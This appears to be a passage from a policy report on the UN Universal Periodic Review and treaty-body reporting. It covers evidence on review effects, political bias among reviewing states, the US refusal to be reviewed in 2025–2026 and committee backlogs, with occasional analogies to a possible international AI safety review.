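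Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the lottery to study all UN members from 2008 to 2020. This is the strongest design of any study of the UPR's effect on conduct. The data cover about 470 country-years with a review and about 1,800 without. Schmidt found that, at least in the short run, a review had no effect, good or bad, on torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights, and did not give citizens or campaign groups a larger part in politics.

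Schmidt did find changes in how governments dealt with past abuses. They granted amnesties to political opponents in 4.4% of review years, compared with 2.4% of other years. Governments that had not prosecuted their own officials for human rights abuses the year before also became more likely to start, with the chance rising from 13.5% to 18.2%. Over the whole period, that comes to roughly nine more amnesties and 22 more cases of a government starting prosecutions.

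Truth commissions, which investigate past abuses, became rarer. Governments set up 28 in years without a review but only one in a review year, when the usual rate would have produced about seven. Amnesties for officials who had violated human rights also became rarer.

Schmidt's explanation is that governments under review do what will make them look good and avoid what might expose them. A president can free a prisoner within days, but stopping torture takes much longer because it often happens in police stations that ministers barely control, or results from poor training. A truth commission may uncover evidence that the next reviewers can use. Reviewers also seldom ask for one. In the first two cycles, 503 comments mentioned impunity but only six mentioned a truth commission. A government facing an AI review might similarly open a testing institute beforehand but put off an inquiry into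 a serious accident.

The lottery had exceptions. The Council required 56 states that were members or about to become members to be reviewed near the end of their terms, and Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early. Schmidt simulated 10,000 alternative lotteries to see how much these exceptions mattered. The finding on opposition amnesties held even when those 56 states kept their real dates, but the findings on prosecutions and truth commissions were less secure in that test.

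Schmidt also repeated the test as if each review had taken place up to three years earlier or later than it did, and found effects only in the true review year. This makes an existing trend a less likely explanation, because a trend would probably have shown up in the neighbouring years too. It also means that Schmidt found no lasting rise in amnesties or prosecutions, although a prisoner released in a review year may well stay free.

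The effect on opposition amnesties was clearest where courts place few limits on the government. Schmidt reasons that leaders in such countries can free prisoners or start trials at short notice. Trials there are also more likely to be for show, and the data record only that prosecutions began, not whether anyone was convicted.

Israel's review in October 2013 shows how hard it is to judge a review's effect in a single case. The Israeli delegation announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that same night. Schmidt believes the government timed the announcement partly to win goodwill. This is plausible, since Israel had boycotted its original review date in January and expected criticism over its prisoners. But the United States had already helped broker an earlier release, and the delegation presented the new one as part of the peace effort. The review may have influenced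 the timing more than the decision to release the prisoners.

All the countries in Schmidt's study belonged to the UPR throughout, so it compares years with a review to years without one. This method would miss any improvement that was the same every year, such as officials behaving slightly better because another review was always coming.

### Changes made before a review

Governments know their review dates years ahead and can act early. Ma and Schmidt (2026), in *Adaptation to International Organizations*, looked for signs of early action in 2,653 speeches at the annual conference of the International Labour Organization. Government delegates mentioned human rights in 16.2% of their speeches before their country's review. After the review, the share was roughly half what would be expected from the speeches of workers' and employers' delegates. If the review had taught diplomats to care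 more about human rights, they should have mentioned the subject more often afterwards.

Speeches are easy to make, but a government might also hurry a real reform before its review. Zambia abolished the death penalty in December 2022, a month before its review. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Recent Death Penalty Abolition Victories at the UN (Updated)* adds that Zambia accepted recommendations at that review to join the international treaty against the death penalty, and joined it in December 2024. A before-and-after study would treat the abolition as something Zambia had done without the review. The approaching date may have helped, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

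Bergquist (2023), in *From Advocacy To Abolition*, examined 30 countries that had abolished the death penalty or ratified the treaty, and concluded that the review appears to influence when a country acts in some circumstances. The study leaves out countries that received the same advice and kept the death penalty, so it cannot show whether the review makes abolition more likely.

Evidence on other legal reforms has a similar weakness. *The “Holy Trinity” of the United Nations Universal Periodic Review* (2018) examined how eight countries dealt with domestic violence in the first two review cycles. Countries that received more recommendations, and more specific ones, made more substantive changes. Specific recommendations may work, or reviewers may be more specific when they know that a government is already drafting a law. Eight countries are too few to tell, and a new law would not show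 that domestic violence had fallen.

The review calendar could help show whether reviews affected when governments acted. Reviews come every four and a half to five years, so by chance about six or seven of Bergquist's 30 countries should have abolished the death penalty in the twelve months before a review. If 15 had, that would be good evidence that the approaching review made governments act sooner, though they might still have abolished it a year or two later without the review.

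## Friends and rivals as reviewers in the Universal Periodic Review

Kofi Annan hoped peer review would end the favouritism of the old Commission on Human Rights, but the reviewers are governments with friends and rivals. In 2003 Sergio Vieira de Mello, then the UN's human rights chief, told the Commission that for its members to accuse each other of being political was "a bit like fish criticizing one another for being wet".

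Tunisia went through one of the first reviews, in 2008, when it was a police state under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated the government. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called the country a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and another donor, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. Terman and Voeten (2017) use the case in *The relational politics of shame* to show how political ties shape a review.

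*Democracies in the universal periodic review* (Fejzullahu, 2023), a master's report from Geneva, summarises an earlier survey by Carraro of participants in the review. Most respondents thought recommendations were often or always politically motivated, about a third thought they seldom were, and nobody thought they never were.

Terman and Voeten accept all this but argue that political ties make the review effective. A government can dismiss criticism as hostility more easily when it comes from a rival than when it comes from a friend.

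### How much partners soften their criticism

Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions (2008 to 2014). They merged UPR Info's five action categories into three levels of severity. Governments accepted 96% of recommendations at level 1, which praise the state or ask for almost nothing; 84% at level 2, which ask for general action; and 56% at level 3, which demand a change in behaviour. The scale measures how much a recommendation demands, not its tone, so a polite request to abolish the death penalty counts as severe.

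They then measured four kinds of tie between each reviewer and the state under review:

- how similarly the two vote in the UN General Assembly
- whether they have a formal military alliance
- whether one sells arms to the other
- how much aid one gives the other

The analysis has two stages, and the first looks at the reviewers. Any UN member may speak at any review, which gave 58,224 possible pairings, but the potential reviewer made a recommendation in only about a quarter of them. This could distort the results, because the friends who choose to speak may be those who want to offer praise. Terman and Voeten therefore estimated who would speak and, allowing for that, how severe their recommendations would be. To separate the two decisions, they needed a factor that makes a state more likely to speak without affecting what it asks for. They used membership of the Human Rights Council, since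 members usually have human rights staff in Geneva who are expected to take part.

In the second stage, the researchers examined which recommendations the state under review accepted. They controlled for each recommendation's severity and subject (in eight broad groups), the gap between that state's human rights record and the reviewer's, and whether the two states belong to the same region. Both stages also account for reviewers who are always tough and governments that accept nearly everything.

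The table gives the results when the model includes all the ties at once.

| Tie | Reviewer's average severity (scale of 1 to 3) | Chance of acceptance, all recommendations | Chance of acceptance, level 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer UN voting (by one standard deviation, a typical difference) | 0.13 lower | 6 points higher | 8 points higher |
| Military alliance | 0.04 lower | No clear effect | No clear effect |
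| Reviewer sells arms to the state under review | No clear effect | 5 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Reviewer gives aid to the state under review | 0.08 lower for each tenth of the reviewer's aid budget that goes there | About 1 point higher for each tenth of the state's aid that comes from the reviewer | No clear effect |

Partners go a little easier on each other. A fall of 0.13 is roughly equivalent to making one in eight recommendations a level milder. There is weaker evidence that countries also go easier on their arms suppliers.

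Partners still make tough demands fairly often. The data contain 1,454 level 3 recommendations from military allies and 339 from arms suppliers.

### Whose recommendations governments accept

A government is six points more likely to accept a recommendation from a state that votes as it does, even when the severity and broad subject are the same. This difference is somewhat larger than the four-point advantage for reviewers with better human rights records, although the two measures use different scales. What a government is asked to do matters far more than who asks, since governments were 28 points less likely to accept level 3 recommendations than level 1 recommendations.

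Alliances raised acceptance by three points when the model left out UN voting, but made no clear difference when the model included it. Allies tend to vote alike, so the effects of alliances and voting are hard to separate in these data.

Fejzullahu gives two examples of a state responding differently to similar requests. In 2018 Mali and South Korea both recommended that China ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China accepted Mali's recommendation but only noted South Korea's. In 2020 Belarus accepted a recommendation from Peru on violence against women but only noted one from Brazil. Fejzullahu calls the Belarus pair almost identical, but Brazil asked for a comprehensive law criminalizing such violence, while Peru asked Belarus only to "consider" reforms to that end. Belarus may have preferred the easier request. The Chinese pair is better evidence because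 both states asked for the same ratification.

### What friends and rivals ask about

Terman and Byun (2022), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, analyzed more than 57,000 recommendations and found that rivals tend to raise issues that threaten the reviewed government's legitimacy, while friends tend to raise safer ones. For example, a rival might ask an authoritarian government about its political prisoners, while a friend might ask about services for disabled people.

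Combined with Terman and Voeten's results, this is a serious problem for peer review. A government is least inclined to listen to the states most willing to raise the worst abuses, and the states it does listen to prefer to discuss other issues. In a review of AI safety, friendly governments might ask a country how it trains its regulators and leave questions about its military AI to its rivals.

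Factors other than alliances also influence what reviewers raise. In *State promotion of global women’s rights in the Universal Periodic Review*, Kim, Mitchell and Zarepour-Arizi (2026) examined which states made several recommendations on women's rights between 2008 and 2022. They expected these to be states where women hold more political power and states with closer ties to international women's rights bodies and agreements. The results were mixed, but international ties predicted recommendations more consistently than domestic conditions did.

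Kim and colleagues treat a large number of such recommendations as a sign of commitment. It may also be a sign of caution, since these recommendations suit a delegation that wants to look active without offending anyone. In Terman and Voeten's data, governments were ten percentage points more likely to accept recommendations on women, children and trafficking than recommendations in the comparison group, and 16 points more likely when the recommendation was severe.

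### North Korea as a reviewer

North Korea has one of the world's worst human rights records, but it has the same right as any other UN member to review other states. *Who gets picked on and why?* (Jang and Woo, 2025) examines how it used that right from 2008 to January 2021. North Korea made recommendations in 111 of 537 reviews. In 2021 it told Australia to end "deep-rooted racism", and it once advised Myanmar to keep its economy growing at an average of 8% a year.

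Jang and Woo tested whether North Korea's recommendations to other countries depended on those countries' human rights records or their politics. They classed requests to continue a policy, share experience or seek help as "back-patting" and everything more demanding as "shaming". An otherwise average country had a 5% chance of receiving at least one shaming recommendation if it had not imposed its own or EU sanctions on North Korea, and a 33% chance if it had. No country received back-patting after imposing sanctions. The chance of shaming also rose from 4% for countries that voted exactly as North Korea did at the UN to about 40% for those whose votes differed most. A country's human rights record made no significant difference.

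The word "shaming" is too strong for some of these recommendations. Jang and Woo's definition includes requests to consider a change or to strengthen a policy, which may be why Cuba and Vietnam, both friends of North Korea, are among the ten countries North Korea shamed most. But the definition is the same for every country, so it doesn't explain why those that imposed sanctions were shamed so much more.

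North Korea has also become more active. Its chance of shaming an average country rose from 3% in the first cycle to 28% in the third. Part of the increase followed a 2014 UN inquiry that found North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity. A government under heavy criticism may therefore use peer review to retaliate.

This is an extreme case of bias in choosing whom to criticise. It is less useful for judging whether biased criticism has an effect, because Jang and Woo did not examine how governments responded to North Korea. A hostile reviewer can also be right. Racism is a problem in Australia whatever North Korea's reason for mentioning it, and rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults that friends overlook.

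### Bad records and friendly speakers

*State human rights performance and recommendations under the universal periodic review* tested whether a state's review reflects its human rights record or only politics, using the full first cycle and 126 reviews from the second. It rated each state from 0 to 14 (best) on freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion. It then counted the recommendations on civil and political rights that called for general or specific action.

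A state received almost four fewer such recommendations for each point better its record scored. The difference between the two ends of the scale is about 50, though this is somewhat inflated because a recommendation that covers two subjects counts twice. The pattern was similar for women's rights. Reviewers as a group evidently notice abuse, even though North Korea apparently ignores it.

States with worse human rights records received more recommendations, but the share that were demanding was similar whatever the state's record. A repressive government therefore receives more demands for action, but also more mild advice and praise, which it can quote at home.

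Some governments have tried to get a more favourable mix of reviewers by filling the speakers' list with allies. In the early years this could keep critics out altogether, because the session had time for only a limited number of speeches of up to three minutes each. Terman and Voeten point out that this limit gave governments a reason to ask friends to sign up, often on the understanding that they would return the favour.

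African and Latin American states received fewer action-oriented recommendations on civil and political rights than expected from their records, and European states received more. This is consistent with some regions protecting their own members, but also with European states attracting more attention for other reasons. The regions did not differ on women's rights.

Since the second cycle, the Council has shortened speeches when necessary so that everyone on the list can speak. Allies of the state under review can no longer keep critics from speaking, but they can still reduce the time each critic gets. Fifty speakers would have nearly three minutes each, but if 55 more allies signed up, everyone would get the usual 80 seconds. An AI safety review could avoid this by choosing a few reviewers by lot and giving them enough time for proper questions.

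### Can a biased review still have influence?

Terman and Voeten's case that it can depends on five claims:

1. Governments want to keep the partners that vote with them, defend them, or supply them with arms and money.
2. Criticising a partner puts the relationship at risk, so governments do it sparingly and mainly when they care about the issue.
3. The government under review knows this, so it takes a partner's criticism as a sign of real concern. It expects criticism from rivals and learns little from it.
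4. It therefore accepts more of the partner's recommendations, to protect the relationship.
5. Having accepted a recommendation in public, it comes under pressure to carry it out.

There is good evidence that partners are milder reviewers and that governments accept more of partners' recommendations. Why they accept more is much less certain, because nobody observed what the governments were thinking. The results for arms suppliers fit the theory well, because a supplier can stop selling. Donors can also stop giving, so under the theory their criticism should carry similar weight. But aid raised acceptance in only some of the models, and it made no clear difference for the most severe recommendations.

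States may accept friends' recommendations more often only because friends ask for less. To account for this, Terman and Voeten compared recommendations of the same severity and on the same broad subject. They also repeated the test with level 3 recommendations alone, and the effect of similar voting grew from six points to eight. If friends' advantage came only from asking for less, the effect should have shrunk.

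This answers only part of the objection. With only eight groups of subjects and three levels of severity, recommendations in the same category can still differ widely. A friend might recommend human rights training for the police while a rival recommends prosecuting a particular general, and both could count as severe recommendations on the same subject. Terman and Byun's finding that friends prefer safer subjects makes this more likely. Friends can also ask beforehand what the government would be willing to accept, as Norvia's neighbour did in the earlier example. A better test would have independent readers rate how burdensome each recommendation is for the government, without knowing who made it.

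Friends may also have no special influence, and governments may merely refuse their rivals. Terman and Voeten note that accepting a rival's recommendation can look like giving in to an enemy. Governments would then accept friends' recommendations more often than rivals', even if a friend's recommendation did no better than an anonymous one. Political bias would then reduce the review's total influence, because governments would reject sensible advice because of who gave it. The study compares closer states with more distant ones and has no neutral reviewer as a baseline.

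Even if friends have extra influence, they may use too little of it. Of every 100 recommendations in the data, about 42 are severe (level 3), and governments accept 56% of those, or between 23 and 24. A reviewer whose UN votes are one standard deviation closer to those of the state under review makes recommendations that are milder by a total of 13 steps per 100, and governments accept about 64% of its severe ones. If all 13 steps come from turning severe recommendations into general ones, 29 severe ones remain and the government accepts about 19. If only five steps come from this, 37 remain and the government accepts about 24, which is no better than before. This rough calculation ignores that friends are also more likely to speak, but it suggests that friends may get no more severe recommendations accepted, because they make fewer of them.

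The claim about public commitments is the least tested, since governments may accept mainly what they already meant to do. Terman and Voeten say their results cannot show whether the review changes how governments behave at home, and they call for research on whether politically motivated criticism affects treaties, laws and respect for rights. The obvious next step would be to check whether governments carry out more of the recommendations they accepted from friends than of equally demanding ones from rivals.

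Silence from friends may also do harm. Terman and Voeten suggest that if the United States and Britain say nothing about executions in Saudi Arabia, the Saudi government may conclude that it can continue them without endangering either relationship.

Campaigners can sometimes persuade friendly governments to speak up. Before Australia's review in January 2021, Save the Children encouraged other states to raise children's rights in the climate crisis. Fejzullahu reports that Australia then received eight recommendations on climate change, up from none at its previous review, and accepted four.

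## The United States' refusal to be reviewed in 2025 and 2026

Governments complained about biased reviewers but kept taking part. According to CGLJ Resource Hub's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), a post from Northeastern University's law school, all 193 UN members had gone through at least three reviews by 2025 and had always sent a national report beforehand. In November 2020, two years after the first Trump administration left the Human Rights Council, the United States still sent a delegation to answer other countries' questions.

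Before 2025, Israel was the only state that had missed its scheduled review. It cut ties with the Council in March 2012, when the Council ordered an inquiry into Israeli settlements, and did not appear for its review in January 2013. According to NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026), Israel was protesting what it called anti-Israel bias. The Council's president drafted a decision, *Non-cooperation of a State under review with the Universal Periodic Review Mechanism* (2013), which members adopted without a vote. They expressed regret, asked the president to urge Israel to return, and set a later date. Israel attended nine months after the missed review, and Human Rights First (2025), an American campaign group, notes that it took part again in 2018 and 2023.

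### Two empty seats

In late August 2025 the US government announced that it would not take part in its fourth review, due on 7 November. It sent no national report. The other two documents were ready, according to Raja's Third World Network article *UN* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) reports that hundreds of organisations had submitted evidence.

The Council gave the American delegation until that afternoon to appear. When nobody came, it adopted a decision on "non-cooperation", again without a vote. Cuba, China and Cyprus (for the European Union) were among the speakers, according to the UN record of the meeting. The Council regretted the absence and called on the United States to resume cooperation. It asked its president to press the matter and report back at regular sessions, and it moved the review to November 2026, or sooner if the United States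 agreed. According to Human Rights Watch, the Council also promised to consider "any appropriate action" if the absence continued.

The Human Rights Council's president had a year to persuade the United States to attend its review. On 29 October 2026, a group of campaign organisations wrote that the country had given no sign it would attend. Their statement appears in *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders.

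On 10 November, the United States became the first country to miss its review twice. The Council adopted another decision by consensus, this time on "continued non-cooperation", as the Associated Press reported in Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026). The review is now scheduled for January 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026). NPR reports that the Council also put off discussing how to respond until early 2027, so as of early December 2026 it had only postponed the review after each absence.

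### The State Department's reasons

In August 2025 a State Department official argued that taking part in the review "implies endorsement" of the Council's mandate and activities and ignores its failure to condemn the worst violators of human rights. The official also said the United States would not accept lectures from Council members such as China and Sudan. In November 2026 a spokesperson called the Council an "irredeemable body" that pushes anti-American rhetoric. The administration has also accused it of bias against Israel.

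The claim that taking part in the review endorses the Council is weak. The first Trump administration left the Council in 2018 but attended the US review in 2020, and nobody seems to have taken its attendance as a change of mind about the Council. Council membership is also legally separate from the review. The Council has 47 elected members, but every UN member state has to undergo the review, so leaving the Council does not exempt a state.

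The complaint that the Council spares the worst violators has more substance. Terman and Voeten's evidence that partners go easier on each other supports it, and so does the praise Ben Ali's Tunisia received in 2008. But the complaint applies less to the review than to the Council's other work, because in the review China and Sudan also have to answer questions, including any from the United States.

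Some critics similarly argued in 2011 that democracies should leave the Council and its procedures. Kofi Annan warned that this would "leave the field free to tyrants to call the shots", according to CGLJ Resource Hub. His warning is hard to test, but other governments cannot easily replace the United States as a reviewer because it has so many allies and aid recipients.

Campaigners think the stated reasons are a cover. Phil Lynch, the director of ISHR, asks in its *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), "What has Washington got to hide?" Jamil Dakwar of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told reporters in Geneva that the administration was violating rights "unabashed", citing its treatment of immigrants and student protesters. The government's absence is equally consistent with dislike of the Council and a wish to avoid awkward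 questions, and a government can have both motives.

Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, was more worried about the institution. If the predominant power "doesn't show up and doesn't even justify why", he told the Associated Press, "then you are in big trouble". The State Department did justify its absence, but its justification may do more damage than silence would have, because any government can say that it has no confidence in the Council.

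### Why the Council cannot review an absent state

When the General Assembly created the review in 2006, it described a dialogue held "with the full involvement of the country concerned". The Council and UPR Info both take this to mean that a review cannot go ahead if the state sends no representative, so a government can stop its own review.

Some rights groups want the Council to review the US in its absence and take evidence about abuses. Other governments have already drawn up questions, including some on the death penalty and abortion restrictions. But UN insiders told NPR that holding the review without the US would set a risky precedent. They argue that even North Korea sends a delegation, and that if a review could proceed without the state concerned, more governments might stay away while rights groups present their evidence.

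A review held without the state would lose much of its value, because nobody would be there to accept recommendations and campaigners at home would have no promises to quote. But the present rule favors states that stay away, since they receive no recommendations while those that attend must respond to a long list. If the session went ahead anyway, the absent government would face criticism without a chance to reply, which might persuade some governments to return. The Council has never tried this, so whether it would attract more governments than it drove away is guesswork.

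The Council's powers against a state that keeps refusing are vague. Under the procedure it adopted in 2007, it must first exhaust all efforts to encourage the state to cooperate, and will then "address, as appropriate" any case of "persistent non-cooperation". The procedure does not specify how many absences count as persistent, and it lists no penalties. The word "continued" in the November 2026 decision may therefore matter. Campaigners already call the US absence persistent, but if the Council did too, it would find another postponement harder to justify.

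Critics have proposed several responses:

- UPR Info would bar a state that has not completed its own review from taking part in other states' reviews.
- The ACLU and its allies have asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on rights in the United States early in 2027.
- Moss, a human rights lawyer who represented campaign groups in the 2006 negotiations over the Council, wants a special session on the United States and a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would monitor its record.

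UPR Info's proposal has the advantage of treating all states alike. It would deter a government that values its right to criticise others, as North Korea seems to, but an administration that has broken off relations with the Council would lose little it still wants.

Moss's measures would keep attention on the United States and might discourage imitators. They could also look like the old Commission's practice of singling out countries, and they would give the State Department a new example of the bias it alleges. The update the ACLU wants is more modest and needs no cooperation from Washington. But it would come from the UN, so the United States would still be reviewed, though not by other states.

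The Council has a chance to change the rules soon. It has until its first regular session of 2027 to decide when the fifth cycle will start, and its president has appointed two facilitators to consult governments and others about the process. Any stricter rule on absence would need support from governments that might later want to skip their own reviews.

### Why Israel came back and the United States has not

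In both cases the Council expressed regret, sent its president to persuade the absent government and set a new date. Israel took part within nine months, but the United States has still not done so after more than a year. The procedure was therefore probably not what changed Israel's mind.

Israeli newspapers reported in 2013 that Germany had warned of serious diplomatic damage if Israel stayed away from its review a second time. They also described a bargain in which Israel wanted full membership of the group of Western states in Geneva and wanted Western governments to stay out of the Council's standing debate on the occupied Palestinian territories. The Western group admitted Israel from January 2014. The press accounts do not show whether the warning or the offer mattered more, but Israel needed the goodwill of partners who could offer it something in return.

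It is much harder to think of an equivalent for the United States, which already belongs to whatever groups it wants to join. Most of the governments that might press it to attend depend on it for trade or protection. By Terman and Voeten's reasoning, a government listens to the partners it fears losing. Germany could use that fear to press Israel, but it would take a much larger risk by pressing the United States.

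The United States had also been one of the review's main defenders. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, the United States helped establish the review and stood by it when other states threatened to withdraw. The review has therefore lost a participant that was also one of the governments best placed to bring other absent states back.

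The two governments' complaints also differ. Israel objected largely to how the Council treated Israel, and Western states could partly remedy that by changing their own behaviour. The State Department objects to the Council's whole record and says that record gives the body "no credibility", so concessions on the speakers' list or the questions would not resolve its complaint. The administration has also left the World Health Organization and imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which suggests that it is refusing more because of its opposition to international institutions in general than because of the review itself. A later administration could reverse the policy as quickly as this one adopted it.

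The United States has so far faced criticism but few other consequences for leaving. Campaigners held meetings in Geneva in November 2025 about its human rights record, and some state and local officials took part. The campaigners had evidence and publicity, but no federal official had to respond. Participation is the lowest rung on the ladder of outcomes, and the United States cannot reach the higher ones until it returns.

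### Have other governments followed?

Nicaragua has come closest. It presented its national report in November 2024 and received recommendations from every region, then stopped cooperating before the Council could adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, most recently to its 65th session, due in mid-2027. Nicaragua was not copying the United States, since it broke with the Council in February 2025, about six months before the United States announced its boycott of the review. *Achieving Universality* (Lane and Storey, 2026), a chapter on withdrawal and non-cooperation, argues that universality means more than applying the review to every state. Nicaragua is an example, since a simple count would include it as a participant because it attended its session, yet it has never told the Council which recommendations it accepts.

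Other governments have kept attending their reviews. The Council reviews about 14 states at a session. Four were due after the United States in November 2025, and two full sessions followed before the campaigners published their statement in October 2026, so roughly 30 governments could have followed the American example. The statement describes only the American and Nicaraguan cases. Libya and Belarus do not appear among the absentees, although neither government welcomes scrutiny. Libya was one of the four, and Belarus's turn came a few days before that of the United States, when the boycott was already public.

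This is good evidence against the fear that the whole system would quickly collapse. Most governments evidently still find it easier to attend than to explain an absence. A small state that depends on aid also faces a risk that the United States does not, because donors may notice if it fails to attend.

But the evidence comes mostly from countries that could not bear the consequences of behaving like the United States. The other four permanent members of the UN Security Council all had their fourth reviews between November 2022 and January 2024, before the boycott, and none has come up for review since. For 17 years nearly every government attended because the others did and because being absent was embarrassing. The American case shows that a government able to bear the embarrassment can leave without a penalty, which matters for any AI review that would need the United States to attend.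 China and Russia will not have to decide whether to follow the United States until their next reviews, towards the end of the decade.

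## Reports to the UN treaty bodies: overdue reports, backlogs and measured effects

Only Israel and the United States have missed a Universal Periodic Review, but governments miss their reports to the treaty bodies far more often. At the end of 2023, 143 of the 197 states that belong to the human rights treaties had at least one overdue report, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (2024). An AI review that relied on written reports could have the same problem. Yet there is evidence that states which keep reporting come to abuse their people less.

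### From one report to the next

Each of the nine core human rights treaties has its own committee of experts. (A tenth body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, mainly visits prisons and other places of detention.) The usual cycle has five steps:

1. The government sends a report on its laws, court decisions and other measures. Under the women's rights convention, it owes one every four years.
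2. The committee replies with a "list of issues", which are written questions about gaps and doubtful claims. Campaign groups help it to find them.
3. A delegation answers further questions from the experts in Geneva.
4. The committee publishes its concluding observations. They acknowledge progress, recommend changes, and tell the government what the next report should cover and when it is due.
5. Between reviews, the committee follows up on what the government has done. Argentina, for example, had a review on women's rights in 2002 and a follow-up in 2004.

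Preeti Saran, who chairs the committee on economic, social and cultural rights, described step 2 as almost a review in itself, because members have to read everything that campaign groups and others have sent about the country. Delays add to the work. If a report waits three years for step 3, much of it will be out of date, and the government and the committee both have to update it.

### What would happen if every state reported

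| | Early 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with no overdue report | Under 20% | 15% | 27% |
| Overdue reports | 569 | 591 | 483 |
| Reports waiting for review | 183 | 441 | 373 |

In 2020, Felix Kirchmeier of the Geneva Human Rights Platform estimated that the committees would need about 70 weeks of meetings to deal with the reports already waiting. The overdue reports would have taken another 219 weeks if states had submitted them (Geneva Academy, *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report*, 2020).

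The committees' plans for 2023 allowed 57 weeks for reviewing states. At that rate, the overdue reports alone would have taken almost four years to review, and the overdue reports and the backlog together about five. By then most states would have owed new reports, so the system kept going only because so many governments reported late or not at all.

The queue more than doubled by the end of 2021 because the pandemic stopped many reviews. More states were up to date with their reports in 2023, and the Secretary-General's report treats that year's figures as a great improvement. But the queue shrank partly because governments submitted fewer reports, about 116 a year from 2020 to 2023, down from 135 a year from 2018 to 2021. The committees reviewed 136 a year in 2022 and 2023. The number of overdue reports may also have fallen partly because fewer came due. Committees set the date for a state's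 next report when they finish a review, so they probably set fewer deadlines during the pandemic.

The backlog has since worsened. At the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), held in June, UN staff expected the committees to complete about 86 reviews in 2026. Two committees would need five years to clear their queues, and another would need four. The average time needed across the committees had almost doubled from about two years in 2023. If every state reported on time, the committees could review each state only about every 18 years on average, and one committee could do so only every 22 years.

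A single AI review would take much less work than the human rights treaty system. The UN assumes that a committee can examine two and a half reports in a week of meetings, and that each week of meetings requires 15 weeks of work by a mid-level official. Reviewing 193 countries every four years would therefore take about 19 weeks of meetings a year and six or seven full-time officials, not counting staff to test models. The human rights committees struggle because together they run nine such systems, with less money than the work requires.

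### Why reports are late or missing

Late, thin or missing reports are often attributed to "reporting fatigue", meaning that a state has more reporting duties than it is able or willing to meet. The term covers several problems that need different remedies.

One difficulty for governments is the number of treaties. States have ratified the nine core treaties 1,404 times, or about seven treaties each. If every treaty required a report every four years, an average government would have to finish one about every seven months, in addition to its report for the Universal Periodic Review. Another difficulty is that the committees follow different procedures. One may ask a government for a full report while another sends it a questionnaire, and UN staff say that governments often do not know which to expect.

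Some governments lack the people to do the work. Richer and larger countries are more likely to report on women's rights in a given year, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, the University of Pennsylvania law school's summary of research by Creamer and Simmons. Of the 483 reports overdue at the end of 2023, 208 were initial reports, owed by states that had joined a treaty but never reported under it. The cause could be weak administration, since a first report has to cover the subject from scratch, but it could equally be indifference.

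Some governments also withhold reports deliberately. Creamer and Simmons found that new democracies were much less likely than other states to report to the Committee against Torture, although the reports they did send were exceptionally good. They suggest that these governments wait until they can handle the consequences of reporting, because active campaign groups are ready to use any admissions against them. Autocracies reported about as often as established democracies, but many of their reports glossed over abuses. The timing of a report therefore doesn't prove how well a government behaves or how open it is.

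*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015) found that a government's record of reporting on torture depended heavily on what nearby countries did, as well as on its own institutions and commitment to human rights. Peer pressure is one plausible reason, since a neighbour's report does not give a ministry more staff to write its own. But officials in neighbouring countries may also have learned from one another how to write the reports.

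The UN's shortage of cash is a different problem, because it stops the committees from reviewing governments that have reported. Member states approve a budget, but many pay late, and the UN has too little in reserve to cover the gap. The UN restricted hiring in July 2023. The General Assembly approved extra staff for the committees in 2024, but the UN had filled none of those posts by the time of the Secretary-General's report that September.

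The UN cut 40% of the committees' meetings in 2025 and 43% in 2026. Committee chairs said they had postponed 39 state reviews and 185 decisions on individual complaints, according to ISHR's *UN80*, which uses an earlier estimate of 30% for the 2025 cut. The disability rights committee met for 12 days instead of 20. It had a backlog of 54 reports, a delay of nearly five years, and more than 30 states were still waiting for their first review.

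Campaign groups blame budget decisions as well as late payment. Amnesty International's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission with other organisations, argues that states have repeatedly refused to fund staff due under their own formula, and that the Secretary-General has sometimes asked for less than the formula allowed. More recently, states cut 18 of the posts that support the committees, or 16% of the 2025 total.

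The formula makes matters worse because it sets each committee's meeting time largely by how many reports the committee received in the previous four years. When governments report less, the committee gets less time, even if it has a long backlog. The backlog gives other governments less reason to report, since nobody may read their reports for four or five years. The formula adds 5% for backlogs, but that is far too little to clear them.

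### Simplified reports, a fixed calendar and national reporting units

Normally a government writes a full report and then answers a committee's questions about it. Under simplified reporting, the committee sends its questions first, and the government's answers serve as the report. The Committee against Torture introduced the method, and in 2014 the General Assembly encouraged the other committees to offer it. By 2024, seven of the eight committees that examine periodic reports offered it.

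The procedure's main aim was to get more reports, but the number has fallen sharply since 2019. A UN official told the chairs in June 2026 that the procedure had arguably failed in this aim. Governments often miss the one-year deadline for answering the questions. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, was still sending out questions but had not been getting reports back.

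Simplified reporting reduces the government's work but adds to the committee's, because the committee has to research a country before it has a report to read. The committee on economic, social and cultural rights spent part of several sessions preparing to offer the procedure, then learned that there was no money for it. The committee on racial discrimination offers it only to governments whose reports are long overdue, and governments that report on time feel penalised.

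The quality of the questions also depends on who helps write them. The women's rights committee used to hold preparatory meetings where campaigners could speak in confidence about things they would be afraid to put in writing. The cash shortage ended those meetings. The committee's chair said that a "very dull question" gets a "very dull reply", and complained that the committee's questions had got worse without them.

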